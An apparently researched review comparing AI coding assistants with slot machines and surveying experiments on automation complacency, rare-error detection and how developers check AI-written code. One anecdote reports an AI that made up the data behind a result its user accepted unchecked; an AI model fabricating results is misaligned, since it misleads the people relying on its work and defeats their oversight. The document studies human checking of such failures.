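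Barton, Yazdani and colleagues (2017) reviewed 51 studies in *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* and reached a more favourable view. Nine studies reported that near misses made people more motivated to play or to persist. Three found that near misses lengthened sessions, but two of these were the experiments by Kassinove and Schare and by Côté and colleagues, and another three found no effect on the number of plays. In *The near-miss effect in online slot machine gambling*, Palmer, Ferrari and Clark (2024) reported a series of preregistered experiments, but they measured motivation, speed and bet size, so their results don't show whether near misses make people play for longer.

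Pisklak and colleagues also ran a test with 296 students. Each play cost 5 cents, and one in five won 40 cents. After 300 plays the wins stopped, and the machine replaced them with near misses for some students and with losses that looked less like wins for others. Among the 178 students who got that far, the two groups kept playing for about equally long. The data were about 2.4 times more likely if near misses had no effect than if they had one, which is weak evidence for no effect. The method may also be too insensitive to detect an effect, since in a further experiment with pigeons, even a symbol that reliably signalled food did not make the birds persist once the food stopped.

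The other 118 students, 40 per cent of the sample, had quit before the wins stopped, even though their machine paid unpredictably and earned them an average of 3 cents a play. The sums were tiny, but the result shows that an irregular schedule of wins can do little to keep people playing when they have something else to do.

Near misses from an assistant carry information, unlike those on a slot machine. Pisklak and colleagues contrast the slot machine with a novice shooting free throws in basketball, who can tell from a ball hitting the rim that the throw was nearly right. A program that works except when a date falls in February is much more like the free throw, because it shows the developer what to ask for next.

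### Losses disguised as wins and dark flow

Thomas's comparison between vibe coding and gambling relies more on a different feature of slot machines, which gambling researchers call a loss disguised as a win. A modern machine lets a player bet on many lines of symbols at once. Someone who bets 20 cents and gets 15 back has lost 5 cents, but the machine plays much the same music and animations as it would for a profit.

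Dixon, Stange and colleagues (2017), in *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play*, measured the effect in 136 regular gamblers at a Canadian casino. Each played 250 spins on a 20-line machine and 250 on a single-line machine, at 20 cents a spin. Both machines returned 92.4 per cent of the money bet, but the single-line machine paid out on 13 spins and the 20-line machine on 82. On 49 of those 82 spins, the payout was smaller than the bet.

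A hidden sensor recorded how hard the gamblers pressed the button for the next spin, as a measure of excitement. They pressed harder after a disguised loss than after an ordinary one, and about as hard as after a small win. Three-quarters of them preferred the 20-line machine. Five studies in Barton and colleagues' review found that players overestimated how often they had won on machines with disguised losses. This is the best evidence from gambling that a machine can inflate people's view of its record, and the cause is misleading feedback. Disguising losses at regular intervals, such as every fourth loss, could mislead players just as well.

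Dixon's laboratory uses the term "dark flow" for a state of absorption in which players lose track of time and their surroundings. The researchers measured it by averaging players' agreement with five statements, including "I forgot everything around me". Dark flow's correlation with the severity of gambling problems was 0.57 on the 20-line machine and 0.49 on the single-line machine. On the 20-line machine, it also had a correlation of 0.51 with symptoms of depression. These correlations can't show whether absorption causes gambling problems or whether people with gambling problems become absorbed more easily. The researchers also fixed the number of spins, so the experiment did not measure whether dark flow keeps people playing.

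Another experiment, *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots*, let players choose between four machines and then measured how long they persisted. Of 33 players, 27 chose one of the two profitable machines, which returned 115 per cent of the money bet. Disguised losses also influenced the choice, as 19 of those 27 picked the profitable machine that had them. Persistence did not differ significantly between the machines, but the experiment had only a 42 per cent chance of detecting a difference.

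The gym's billing function resembles a disguised loss, and the passing tests have the same effect as the celebratory music. Thomas adds that the quantity of code and the visible signs of an agent working hard may produce the same feeling. A slot player can compare the 15 cents won with the 20 cents bet, but the gym developer has no such figures on the screen.

*Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour* (Scarfe, Stange and Dixon, 2020) reports an experiment in which a slot machine played a negative sound after disguised losses. Players then reacted to them more like ordinary losses. The machine could identify disguised losses because it had a record of the bet and the payout. A coding agent could give a similar warning about a failed test, but not about an error that neither it nor the tests had detected.

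### From unpredictable reward to addiction

Zack, St. George and Clark (2020) argue in *Dopaminergic signalling of uncertainty and the aetiology of gambling addiction* that uncertain reward is central to what makes gambling addictive. Their argument centres on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain that is involved in learning about rewards and seeking them. A summary by the Centre for Gambling Research at UBC, where Clark works, adds that the uncertainty has to be resolved, and that speed, near misses, losses disguised as wins and a false sense of control may amplify its effect. Both the chance of a reward and its size can be uncertain. In a 2003 experiment by Fiorillo and colleagues, the dopamine response was strongest when the chance of reward was 50 per cent, and also when the size of the reward varied most.

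With an assistant, some of these layers are more uncertain than others. The variance of a success-or-failure outcome is *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is again the chance of reward. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 at 50 per cent and is only 0.09 at the gym developer's 90 per cent, so there is fairly little uncertainty about whether the next prompt will succeed. But the value of a success ranges from a corrected typo to a finished program, and the time it takes varies too, so even an assistant that never failed would give unpredictable rewards.

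The strongest evidence that unpredictability itself matters comes from rats. *Chronic exposure to a gambling-like schedule of reward predictive stimuli* describes an experiment by Singer and colleagues in which rats pressed a lever for sweetened water in 55 daily sessions. One group earned it after exactly 20 presses, the other after an unpredictable number that averaged 20. The researchers later gave both groups a small dose of amphetamine, which acts on the dopamine system, and it produced 50 per cent more movement in the second group. The groups moved equally after an injection of salt water. Since the average reward was the same, the irregular schedule seems to have made the rats more sensitive to the drug, but that is different from making them press the lever for longer.

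*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* reports that rats are drawn more to a signal that predicts food half the time than to one that predicts it every time. Heck and colleagues (2026) describe the effects of uncertainty in animals as robust but say they have received limited attention in research on humans. The human experiments they cite show that uncertain cues capture attention even when this harms performance on a task.

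Most people exposed to these schedules do not become addicted. Kruger, Dixon and colleagues note in *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect* (2021) that only a small proportion of slot-machine players have gambling problems. Dixon's experiment included 39 problem gamblers among its 136 participants, but the researchers had recruited them deliberately. Personality also matters. In the Nottingham experiment, more impulsive people tended to keep playing longer after the wins stopped.

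*Recent advances in understanding how compulsivity is related to behavioural addictions* places gambling on a spectrum, with gambling disorder at the severe end, where people continue or escalate their gambling despite the harm it does them. Risky gambling often does not become a disorder, and even problematic behaviour can persist or improve without becoming one. According to the review, too few large studies have followed people over time to show how such addictions begin. If real slot machines addict only a few of their players, an assistant's irregular success is unlikely to addict a typical developer.

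### Developers who keep prompting

Some developers describe using AI tools in ways that sound compulsive. LeadDev interviewed nearly a dozen professional and amateur developers, several of whom had badly disrupted their sleep. Chuck, who works in AI security at a semiconductor company, often codes with agents into the early morning and sometimes naps in his car in a remote part of the company car park. Naz Avo, who founded a software company, felt guilty closing his laptop and skipped sleep because he had not used up the day's allowance on his AI tools. His friends complained that he was never available.

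Dhyey Mavani, an AI researcher, gives LeadDev the slot-machine explanation, that agents supply "constant, unpredictable micro-rewards". But other details in the interviews suggest more ordinary reasons for working late. Chuck has 27 years of ideas he never had time to build, and he worries that someone else will build them first. Bhavin Sheth, another founder, says that before agents, "you'd stop because you got stuck." Now he keeps going and loses track of time, "especially when things are working". By his account, people work late because they fail less often, whereas the slot-machine explanation has them persisting through unrewarded attempts.

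The blog post *Some thoughts on LLM coding* argues more directly that hit-and-miss output is a variable reward schedule and therefore addictive. Its best supporting point is that users may become superstitious, crediting a particular phrase when a prompt happens to work and repeating it from then on, much as the Nottingham players credited a useless drug. The post doesn't measure how often this happens, and someone could believe in magic phrases without prompting compulsively.

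Lost sleep and neglected friends are real harms, but we can't tell from these interviews and essays how common they are. LeadDev's reporter spoke to people with a story to tell, did not compare them with developers who work without AI, and did not use an addiction scale. Hours of use would be a poor substitute for one, since clinicians diagnose gambling disorder by looking for signs such as failed attempts to stop, gambling more than intended and chasing losses. Avo's story fits doing more than intended better than failing to stop, since he began closing his laptop at 6 p.m., noticed that he made better decisions the next day, and now goes to bed at 11.

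Psychologists have had a similar argument about social media, and it suggests better tests for the label "AI addiction". Gunschera and colleagues (2026) identify two processes from theories of addiction that researchers could look for in social media use: wanting something without liking it, and continuing to seek a reward after it has lost its value. An experimenter could test developers for the second by letting them finish the program they need, then watching whether they keep prompting for features nobody wants. Ronacher's little-used tools look a little like this, but he may have just overestimated their usefulness.

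### What a prompt pays

The main difference between an assistant and a slot machine is the average return. Dixon and colleagues report that slot machines pay back 85 to 98 per cent of the money wagered, and always less than 100, so a person who keeps playing can expect to lose. If an assistant saves a developer more time on average than it takes, the developer has a reason to keep prompting other than addiction.

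Whether the gym developer is playing a losing game can depend on checking for silent failures. Suppose each of the twenty prompts takes two minutes and each correct result saves half an hour. The seventeen correct results save 510 minutes for 40 minutes of prompting, a net gain of 470 minutes. If the billing error then takes up ten hours, the developer ends up 130 minutes worse off, after a week in which 18 of 20 tries felt like wins. Spending one minute checking each of those 18 results would preserve a gain of about seven and a half hours if it caught the error.

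Slot machines are also much faster. In Pisklak and colleagues' experiment each play took 2.4 seconds, so a student could see 750 outcomes in the half-hour that an agent might spend on one job. If rapid play adds to the danger, agents should be safer than slot machines, with quick chatbot requests somewhere in between. But the Nottingham players with rare wins persisted longer when the pauses were longer, so the researchers warned that forced breaks meant to protect gamblers might backfire. A long wait for an agent may not protect the user either, particularly if they start a second agent in the meantime.

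A gambler pays for each spin and eventually runs out of money, but a developer with a monthly subscription often pays nothing extra for another prompt until the day's allowance is gone. For Avo, the unused allowance even became a reason to continue. This kind of pricing makes stopping feel wasteful, and it would do so even if the assistant were perfectly reliable.

All the experiments on persistence varied the rewards from slot machines or food dispensers. None varied how predictably an AI assistant succeeded and then counted how many prompts people sent after it began to fail. The claim that irregular success keeps developers prompting is therefore based on analogy and developers' self-reports.

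These gambling experiments did not measure checking either, and the developers who discuss it mostly give other reasons for its decline. *Some thoughts on LLM coding* blames the tedium of careful review and the temptation to skim code whose general shape looks right. Thomas Jiralerspong, an AI researcher who calls himself a "slopaholic", blames success. His *Chasing the Karpathy Peak (and Falling Off Slop Cliff)* (2026) describes a user who at first checks everything, then gets so many good results that checking feels like a waste of time. The user goes from one experiment a day to ten, and one of them beats the previous best method by 15 per cent. When a friend asks which dataset that experiment used, the user doesn't know, and it turns out that the AI had made up the data, with only five distinct examples among a thousand. Jiralerspong says something very similar happened to him.

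## Experiments on monitoring imperfect automation

Decades earlier, aviation psychologists measured a similar decline in checking among people watching gauges rather than reading code. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran the best-known of these studies, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, with 40 people and a simple flight simulator on a personal computer. In the first of two experiments, 24 people did three tasks at once for four half-hour sessions. They manually kept a drifting target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks. They also watched four gauges for faults, most of which the computer dealt with.

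An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the procedure. Sixteen times every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, a fault pushed a gauge's pointer off centre. If the computer detected the fault, it turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. If the computer missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault disappeared. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

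The computer's misses were much like silent failures, because the green light had the same effect as the tests that the gym's billing function passed, and participants got feedback only on the faults they caught.

The computer always caught 14 of every 16 faults (87.5 per cent) for some participants and 9 of every 16 (56.25 per cent) for others. For the rest, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Average reliability was therefore about 72 per cent in both the constant and the alternating condition.

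According to a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, people detected an average of 33 per cent of automation failures when the automation's reliability was constant and 82 per cent when it alternated. Detection rates did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but the gap was large after about 20 minutes. People in both conditions performed similarly on the joystick and fuel tasks, so the better monitors were not neglecting their other work.

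In the second experiment, another 16 people had only the gauges to watch. They caught the failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or alternating. Monitoring was poor only when other tasks competed for attention, so dull work or hard-to-read gauges alone don't explain the poor monitoring in the first experiment.

### Changing odds and unpredictable failures

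This result seems to contradict the slot-machine claim's third premise, that unpredictable success makes people check less. If it did, the people with alternating automation should have missed more failures, but they missed far fewer.

But "variable" means something different in this experiment than in "variable-ratio schedule". On a variable-ratio schedule, such as a slot machine with fixed odds, each outcome is unpredictable but the average stays the same. The constant condition, in which people monitored badly, was closer to this, because faults came at irregular times and the computer's chance of catching them never changed. In the alternating condition, faults were just as irregular, but the computer's chance of catching them also changed every ten minutes.

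People in the experiment watched more closely when the automation's failure rate kept changing. The results can't show whether unpredictable individual failures help or harm checking, because no participant had automation that failed in a regular pattern, such as on every eighth fault.

Parasuraman and his colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment. People form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and each similar encounter strengthens that view. A fixed view is harder to form when the automation keeps changing. The change was also fairly easy to notice, since the red light came on 14 times in one ten-minute period and 9 times in the next. The learning model described earlier reproduced the benefit of variable reliability without including any beliefs about the device.

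An AI assistant could resemble either condition. A developer who asks for the same kind of web page every day may see a steady success rate and stop looking closely. One who moves between familiar web pages and an obscure payment system may see the rate rise and fall and stay more alert, but only if the failures are visible.

### Repeating the experiment

*Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2008) reviews the follow-up studies. Experienced pilots also became poor monitors of the automation. Moving the gauges to the centre of the screen did not help, so participants in the first study probably hadn't missed faults simply because the gauges were off to one side. Doubling the manual training from 30 to 60 minutes did not help either, and people still monitored constant automation worse than variable automation. In another experiment, giving people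 feedback on their performance did not improve detection.

One of the researchers from the 1993 study also co-wrote the review, and many of the replications come from the same group, which makes independent work more valuable. In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told participants how the automation's reliability depended on the situation, and tracked their eye movements. The explanation improved failure detection and changed how people scanned the screen. The original effect therefore seems to depend partly on what people know about the automation. A developer who knows that an assistant struggles with refunds has a reason to check the billing function, even if the assistant has done well on everything else.

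Some studies have found little or no complacency. In 1989, Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone gave people an air traffic monitoring task with and without computer help, and the help did not reliably make them worse at noticing conflicts between aircraft. Their participants had no other task, so the result fits the second experiment from 1993. Research on partly automated cars is also inconsistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some studies found drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on, but others did not.

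Eye tracking can help separate people who never looked from people who looked and missed the problem. Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman found in 2005 that air traffic controllers who missed a conflict after their automated aid failed had looked at the radar less often than those who caught it. Experiments by Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Linda Onnasch (2012) suggest three ways people come to follow bad advice. Some do not check all the relevant information, some see contradictory information and discount it, and some look at it without taking it in. A record of which files a developer opened would show only the first, incomplete checking.

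The kind of error also affects how often people notice it. *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 96 people monitored several automated displays that were 70, 85 or 95 per cent reliable. Participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and they detected fewer failures when the workload was high. A false alarm points to something a person can inspect, while a miss gives no such prompt. Similarly, if an automated code reviewer wrongly flags a correct line, the developer will probably look at it, but if it overlooks a faulty line, nothing draws attention there.

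### The first failure

In the 1993 experiment, the automation failed at least twice every ten minutes. Much automation fails far less often, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested people with a system that failed only once in a 30-minute session. People doing several tasks at once were less likely to notice the failure if it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. No earlier failure had made them wary, and their attention had more time to drift.

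People start watching again once they notice that something has gone wrong. For the last 20 minutes of the first 1993 experiment, the researchers switched the gauge automation off, so every fault needed a human response. People who had used constant automation then caught more faults than before, but they still did worse than people who had used alternating automation.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch found that failures changed people's later behaviour more than successes did. This gives some hope for overseers, since one failure could undo part of the effect of many successes. The finding also fits Pearce and Hall's theory that surprise attracts attention.

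All of this requires the person to notice the failure. Tan and colleagues describe "silent reliability degradation", in which automation gets worse without warning and people have to infer the change from a few scattered errors while they keep working. Someone has to find the gym developer's billing error before anyone can infer such a change from it.

A first failure can also take different forms. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish between an aid that gives wrong advice and one that gives no advice when it should. They link the first to automation bias and the second to complacency. In the gauge experiments, the automation failed by not giving help. When an AI assistant fails to write the billing function correctly, it usually supplies a plausible function rather than none, so the overseer has to reject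 an answer as well as notice a problem.

### Average reliability

The 1992 report found no significant difference between people whose automation caught a constant 87.5 per cent of faults and those whose automation caught a constant 56.25 per cent. This is surprising, because people with the less reliable automation had seven failures to catch every ten minutes instead of two. But each group had only about six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

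Later studies found that the reliability of automation affected how people monitored it. In an experiment that Singh and colleagues describe, the level of reliability significantly affected how many failures people detected. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) linked poorer monitoring to higher reliability and greater trust. Manzey and colleagues (2014) found that people checked alarms against the underlying evidence less often when the alarms were more reliable.

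People also respond differently to different kinds of unreliability. In 2010, Gérard and Manzey reduced the share of alarms that were correct from 90 to 70 per cent, and people's unquestioning responses to alarms fell by roughly 25 per cent. People's reliance on the alarm's silence also fell by about 25 per cent when the share of silences that were correct dropped only from 98 to 93 per cent. So people can be quite sensitive to rare misses, at least when they find out about them.

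Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon (2007) studied whether people perform better with imperfect automation than without it, which is a separate question from whether they check less. They combined experiments that compared people using an imperfect aid with people working alone. They estimated that an aid has to be right about 70 per cent of the time to improve performance, and that people would do better without a less reliable one.

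Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis with stricter statistics in *Separation Management*, written for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They wanted to know whether a tool for predicting conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more air traffic controllers. Across 12 studies, they estimated the threshold at 65 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 per cent, which is too wide to treat 65 or 70 per cent as a cut-off.

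They also found that the tool's own reliability depended on what they counted. It scored above the whole range if they counted as successes a large number of aircraft pairs that it correctly left alone, and below the range if they counted none of these. AI-written code raises the same difficulty, so a reliability threshold means little until someone decides what counts as an error. If an assistant writes ten functions of 100 lines each, with one faulty line in each function, it is 99 per cent reliable by line and 0 per cent reliable by function.

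In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people automated aids that were 60, 85 or 96 per cent reliable. The two more reliable aids improved people's ability to tell signals from noise, but earlier studies had found that people with such aids fall well short of the best possible performance. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes how people with a very reliable aid often do worse than if they had followed it every time. It adds that people may keep depending on an aid that is right less than about 75 per cent of the time, even when they would do better to ignore it.

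More checking is not always better, because an overseer who keeps overruling a good assistant may introduce mistakes. For example, a developer might see the billing function handle cancelled charges in an unfamiliar way, mistake this for a bug, and break the part that worked by changing it.

### When errors become rare

As an assistant improves, its errors become rarer, and this alone makes the remaining errors harder to catch. The best evidence comes from experiments on visual search. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to checking luggage X-rays. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only one image in 100 did, they missed 30 per cent.

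This low-prevalence effect has at least two likely causes. People who expect to find nothing stop searching sooner, and they want stronger evidence before saying that they have found something. Some misses also happen because people press a key too hastily. When Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, people missed far fewer rare targets. But Wolfe and colleagues (2007) also allowed corrections, using more realistic luggage images, and still found a substantial effect.

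Professionals show the effect too. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) found it in newly trained airport screeners. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped test cases into radiologists' ordinary breast-screening work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed about 30 per cent of the cancers in the test cases. Radiologists who read the same cases in a session where half showed cancer missed about 12 per cent.

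An earlier experiment by David Gur and colleagues (2003) seemed to contradict this. They varied how often chest images contained abnormalities, from 2 to 28 per cent, and found no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. However, they measured accuracy by how well the radiologists could tell normal images from abnormal ones, which can stay the same even if radiologists start wanting more evidence before they report an abnormality.

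Targets appeared at random in these experiments whether they were common or rare, so rarity can reduce detection without any change in how regularly targets appear.

A more reliable assistant can still be safer overall. The share of all outputs that contain an error and get past the overseer is:

*p* × *m*

Here *p* is error prevalence, and *m* is the share of errors that the overseer misses. Suppose an older assistant writes 1,000 functions, 20 per cent of them faulty, and a careful developer misses one fault in ten:

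1,000 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 20 undetected faults

A newer assistant gets only 2 per cent wrong, but the developer has become less careful and now misses four faults in ten:

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.40 = 8 undetected faults

The developer is four times as likely to miss any given fault, yet the finished program contains fewer than half as many. Now suppose that the new assistant is only moderately better and gets 10 per cent of functions wrong. If the developer relaxes just as much, the result is worse than before:

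1,000 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 40 undetected faults

Better automation leaves more errors unnoticed if the share that people miss grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. If that share quadruples, a new assistant has to make fewer than a quarter as many errors to reduce the total missed. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's experiment, the miss rate rose about fourfold when the target tools became 50 times rarer, so people missed about 35 tools per 1,000 images when tools were common and 3 when they were rare.

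Counting errors this way treats them all as equally serious. If the new assistant eliminates typos and crashes but still leaves refunds out of members' balances, eight undetected faults could do more harm than 20 did before. The remaining errors may also be harder to find because the easy ones are gone. The search experiments did not test this, since their rare tools looked the same as their common ones.

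### How much the machine does

Two automated systems that are right equally often can affect people differently if one takes over more of the job. Researchers call how much of the job a system takes over its degree of automation. A low-degree system might highlight suspicious-looking lines of code, a higher-degree one might recommend a repair, and a still higher one might make the repair itself, as a coding agent does.

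*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens et al., 2013) is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. People with more highly automated systems performed better and had less work while the automation functioned properly, but when it failed, they coped worse and understood less of what was going on. These losses were most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting an action.

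Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect because, as his 2021 talk *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* explains, a taller tree falls harder. The likely reason is that people have to keep track of a situation to make decisions themselves, but can lose track of it when they receive finished decisions. For example, someone who only approved the gym's billing code might never have considered the difference between a refund and a cancelled charge, which they would have had to think about if they had written the code.

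Few of those experiments involved professionals in realistic workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) therefore had expert operators use different degrees of automation in a full nuclear plant simulator. Their paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reports no such trade-offs. Expertise, procedures and teamwork might protect operators from the losses that students suffer in simpler simulations.

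In their reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argue that the simulation and its measures were not a fair test. Neither the meta-analysis nor a single simulator study can establish whether the effect occurs among experts in complex jobs.

Developers often use two kinds of automation at once. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) examines this situation in simulated air traffic control, where people used a low-degree aid that highlighted aircraft at risk of conflict and a second, higher-degree aid. The results suggest that having both could help when the higher-degree aid fails and the highlighting still works. If the highlighting fails too, people detect the higher-degree aid's failure less well, apparently because they have been relying on the highlights to decide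 where to look.

Tests can miss the same mistakes that a coding agent makes. A failed test shows the developer where to look, but if a faulty billing function passes its tests, a developer who reads only the code behind failed tests will never see it. The risk is greater when the agent writes its own tests, since a misunderstanding about refunds could affect both the function and the tests.

### From gauges to code and prose

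Some of these results depend on the equipment. A gauge fault lasted ten seconds, so a person looking at the fuel tanks during that time could miss it entirely. A developer can reread finished code at any time, so this danger is more realistic for someone watching an agent work, when an important warning may scroll past among hundreds of routine messages.

The effect of competing tasks is more likely to carry over. A developer who starts three agents and answers email while they run divides attention much as the simulator's users did, so setting aside time only for review should help. But it would not guarantee the near-perfect detection of the second 1993 experiment. Those users could spot an off-centre pointer at a glance, whereas a reviewer must understand what a function should do to notice that it treats refunds incorrectly. The gauge experiments may therefore underestimate how much people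 would miss in code even when they do look.

The low-prevalence effect probably carries over in part. Anyone reviewing a long document has to decide when to stop looking, and someone who has found nothing in the last 50 will be tempted to stop early. Reluctance to report a problem could matter too, particularly if a junior developer has to tell a colleague that apparently good code is wrong. Hasty key presses matter less, because a reviewer can usually change their mind before the code goes live.

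The 70 per cent threshold should not carry over to AI assistants, because it comes mostly from aids that help people detect or diagnose something, which people can often do unaided. An assistant that is right only half the time may be very useful if its mistakes take seconds to spot and its successes save an hour, whereas one that is right 95 per cent of the time may not be worth using if finding its mistakes means redoing all the work.

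Visual attention can catch only some of the errors in prose. Searching a draft for a misspelled name is fairly similar to searching an image for a tool, and a more attentive reader will find more mistakes. But an invented reference can look exactly like a real one, and then even a fully vigilant editor can't detect it without checking a library catalogue.

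## Experiments on checking AI-written code and text

The gym's billing error comes from an experiment in which Dissanayake and colleagues recorded which of a coding agent's mistakes its users caught. All 36 participants knew basic Python, and most rated themselves as intermediate programmers. Each did six short tasks. The agent put its code straight into the file, so participants reviewed finished work rather than approving individual commands. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent about it. They also had to run a fixed set of tests, and could hand in the code only once it passed. They were warned that these tests covered only basic functionality.

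The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it had a defect that the tests did not catch. In the remaining two, tests failed and a comment pointed to the problem. Participants did the tasks in two rounds, each with one task of each kind, and saw their first-round results before starting the second round.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. After each task they rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that the code met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or a 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect survived. In the second round, average confidence was 4.22 when they had fixed the defect and 3.94 when they had not, so the ratings were of little use for detecting missed errors.

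Success depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Joins classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report the status of machines | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
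| Merge duplicate tags | Separates tags that differ only in capital letters | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Calculate members' bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The billing error was the easiest of the six to find. The hardest was a single comparison that used "less than or equal to" where the code needed "less than".

Participants with more skill in Python fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to agents did no better or worse than those who rarely did. The frequent users might have done worse if continued use wore down the habit of checking, but 36 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

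### Many checks, few of them useful

Most participants checked the agent's work. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, they did something beyond running the required tests. In 23 tasks they made only a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In 40 they examined a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those checks produced evidence of the defect. Of those 35 cases, participants failed to recognise the problem in five, recognised it but failed to fix it in four, and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted check.

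The slot-machine claim's third premise is that people check less. In this study, checking the wrong thing was a more common problem than checking less. One participant had run the tests and "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Counting checks would also have missed the improvement between rounds. Participants made extra checks in 92 per cent of tasks in the first round and 91 per cent in the second, while the share of defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. The clearest change was in how often they recognised the defect, which rose from 31 to 54 per cent.

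Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Part of that difference is probably time spent repairing the code after finding the problem. They were not typing for 62 per cent of the time on the successful tasks, compared with 43 per cent on the others, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. So an overseer who sends the agent many messages may be examining its work less closely than one who types little.

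People who use AI do not always spend less effort on checking. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had 76 developers do a programming task and then label what they had been doing at each point in a screen recording. Those who used AI focused more on evaluating and verifying results. However, the researchers put people who rarely used AI for programming in the no-AI group, so the groups differed from the start. They also did not vary the AI's errors, and people who spend more time verifying do not necessarily find more errors.

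### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, a visible failure made no difference overall to how often participants fixed silent defects. They fixed 39 per cent of those that came before a visible failure and 40 per cent of those that came after one.

The second figure combines two groups with very different results. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after the visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If the intervening task had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur 4.6 per cent of the time, according to a test that accounted for the same people doing several tasks. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty.

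At face value, a visible failure improves checking for one task, and a single correct result undoes the benefit. The simple form of the Pearce–Hall rule, in which attention depends only on the previous outcome, predicts something similar. The gym developer had two visible failures in twenty tasks, so at most two other tasks would benefit from extra attention.

But the smaller group's rate of 9 per cent is suspiciously low, because it should have returned to about 39 per cent if alertness had merely worn off. A correct result after a failure may make people more trusting than they were before, but chance and task difficulty could also explain the drop. If the true rate were 39 per cent and the tasks were independent, participants would fix at most one defect in 11 about 4 per cent of the time and at most two about 13 per cent of the time, so one more success would have made the result much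 less surprising. The published figures also differ by about one success, since 12 and 1 make 13 out of 35, or 37 per cent, whereas 40 per cent of 35 is 14.

The results were not independent either, because twelve people supplied the 24 and six supplied the 11. Some tasks were much harder than others, and the paper names only two that appeared in both groups. In the smaller group, the task with the silent defect always came last in its round, when people may have been tired.

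The feedback between rounds complicates the comparison further. The percentages are consistent with a count that restarted each round. If so, about half of the defects counted as coming before a visible failure were in the second round, when every participant had already experienced one in the first. They had also learned by then which of their first three solutions were wrong. One participant said this made them suspect "a trap in the questions" and check more thoroughly. This feedback and practice may each explain some of the improvement in the second round. To measure how quickly alertness fades, an experiment would need to use the same tasks after a visible failure and randomly assign whether zero, one or several correct results come in between.

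### When half the answers are wrong

People can miss errors even when errors are common and finding them is their only job. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a result meets a condition and raises an error if it doesn't. Each programmer saw ten functions with AI-written assertions, about half of them wrong, and judged whether each assertion was correct. One wrong assertion looked plausible but rejected correct answers whenever a list contained duplicates.

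The programmers correctly judged 74 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, about what they would have got by guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. AI-written explanations in plain English did not improve their judgements overall. Poor explanations made programmers less accurate than good ones did, but more confident than they were with no explanation.

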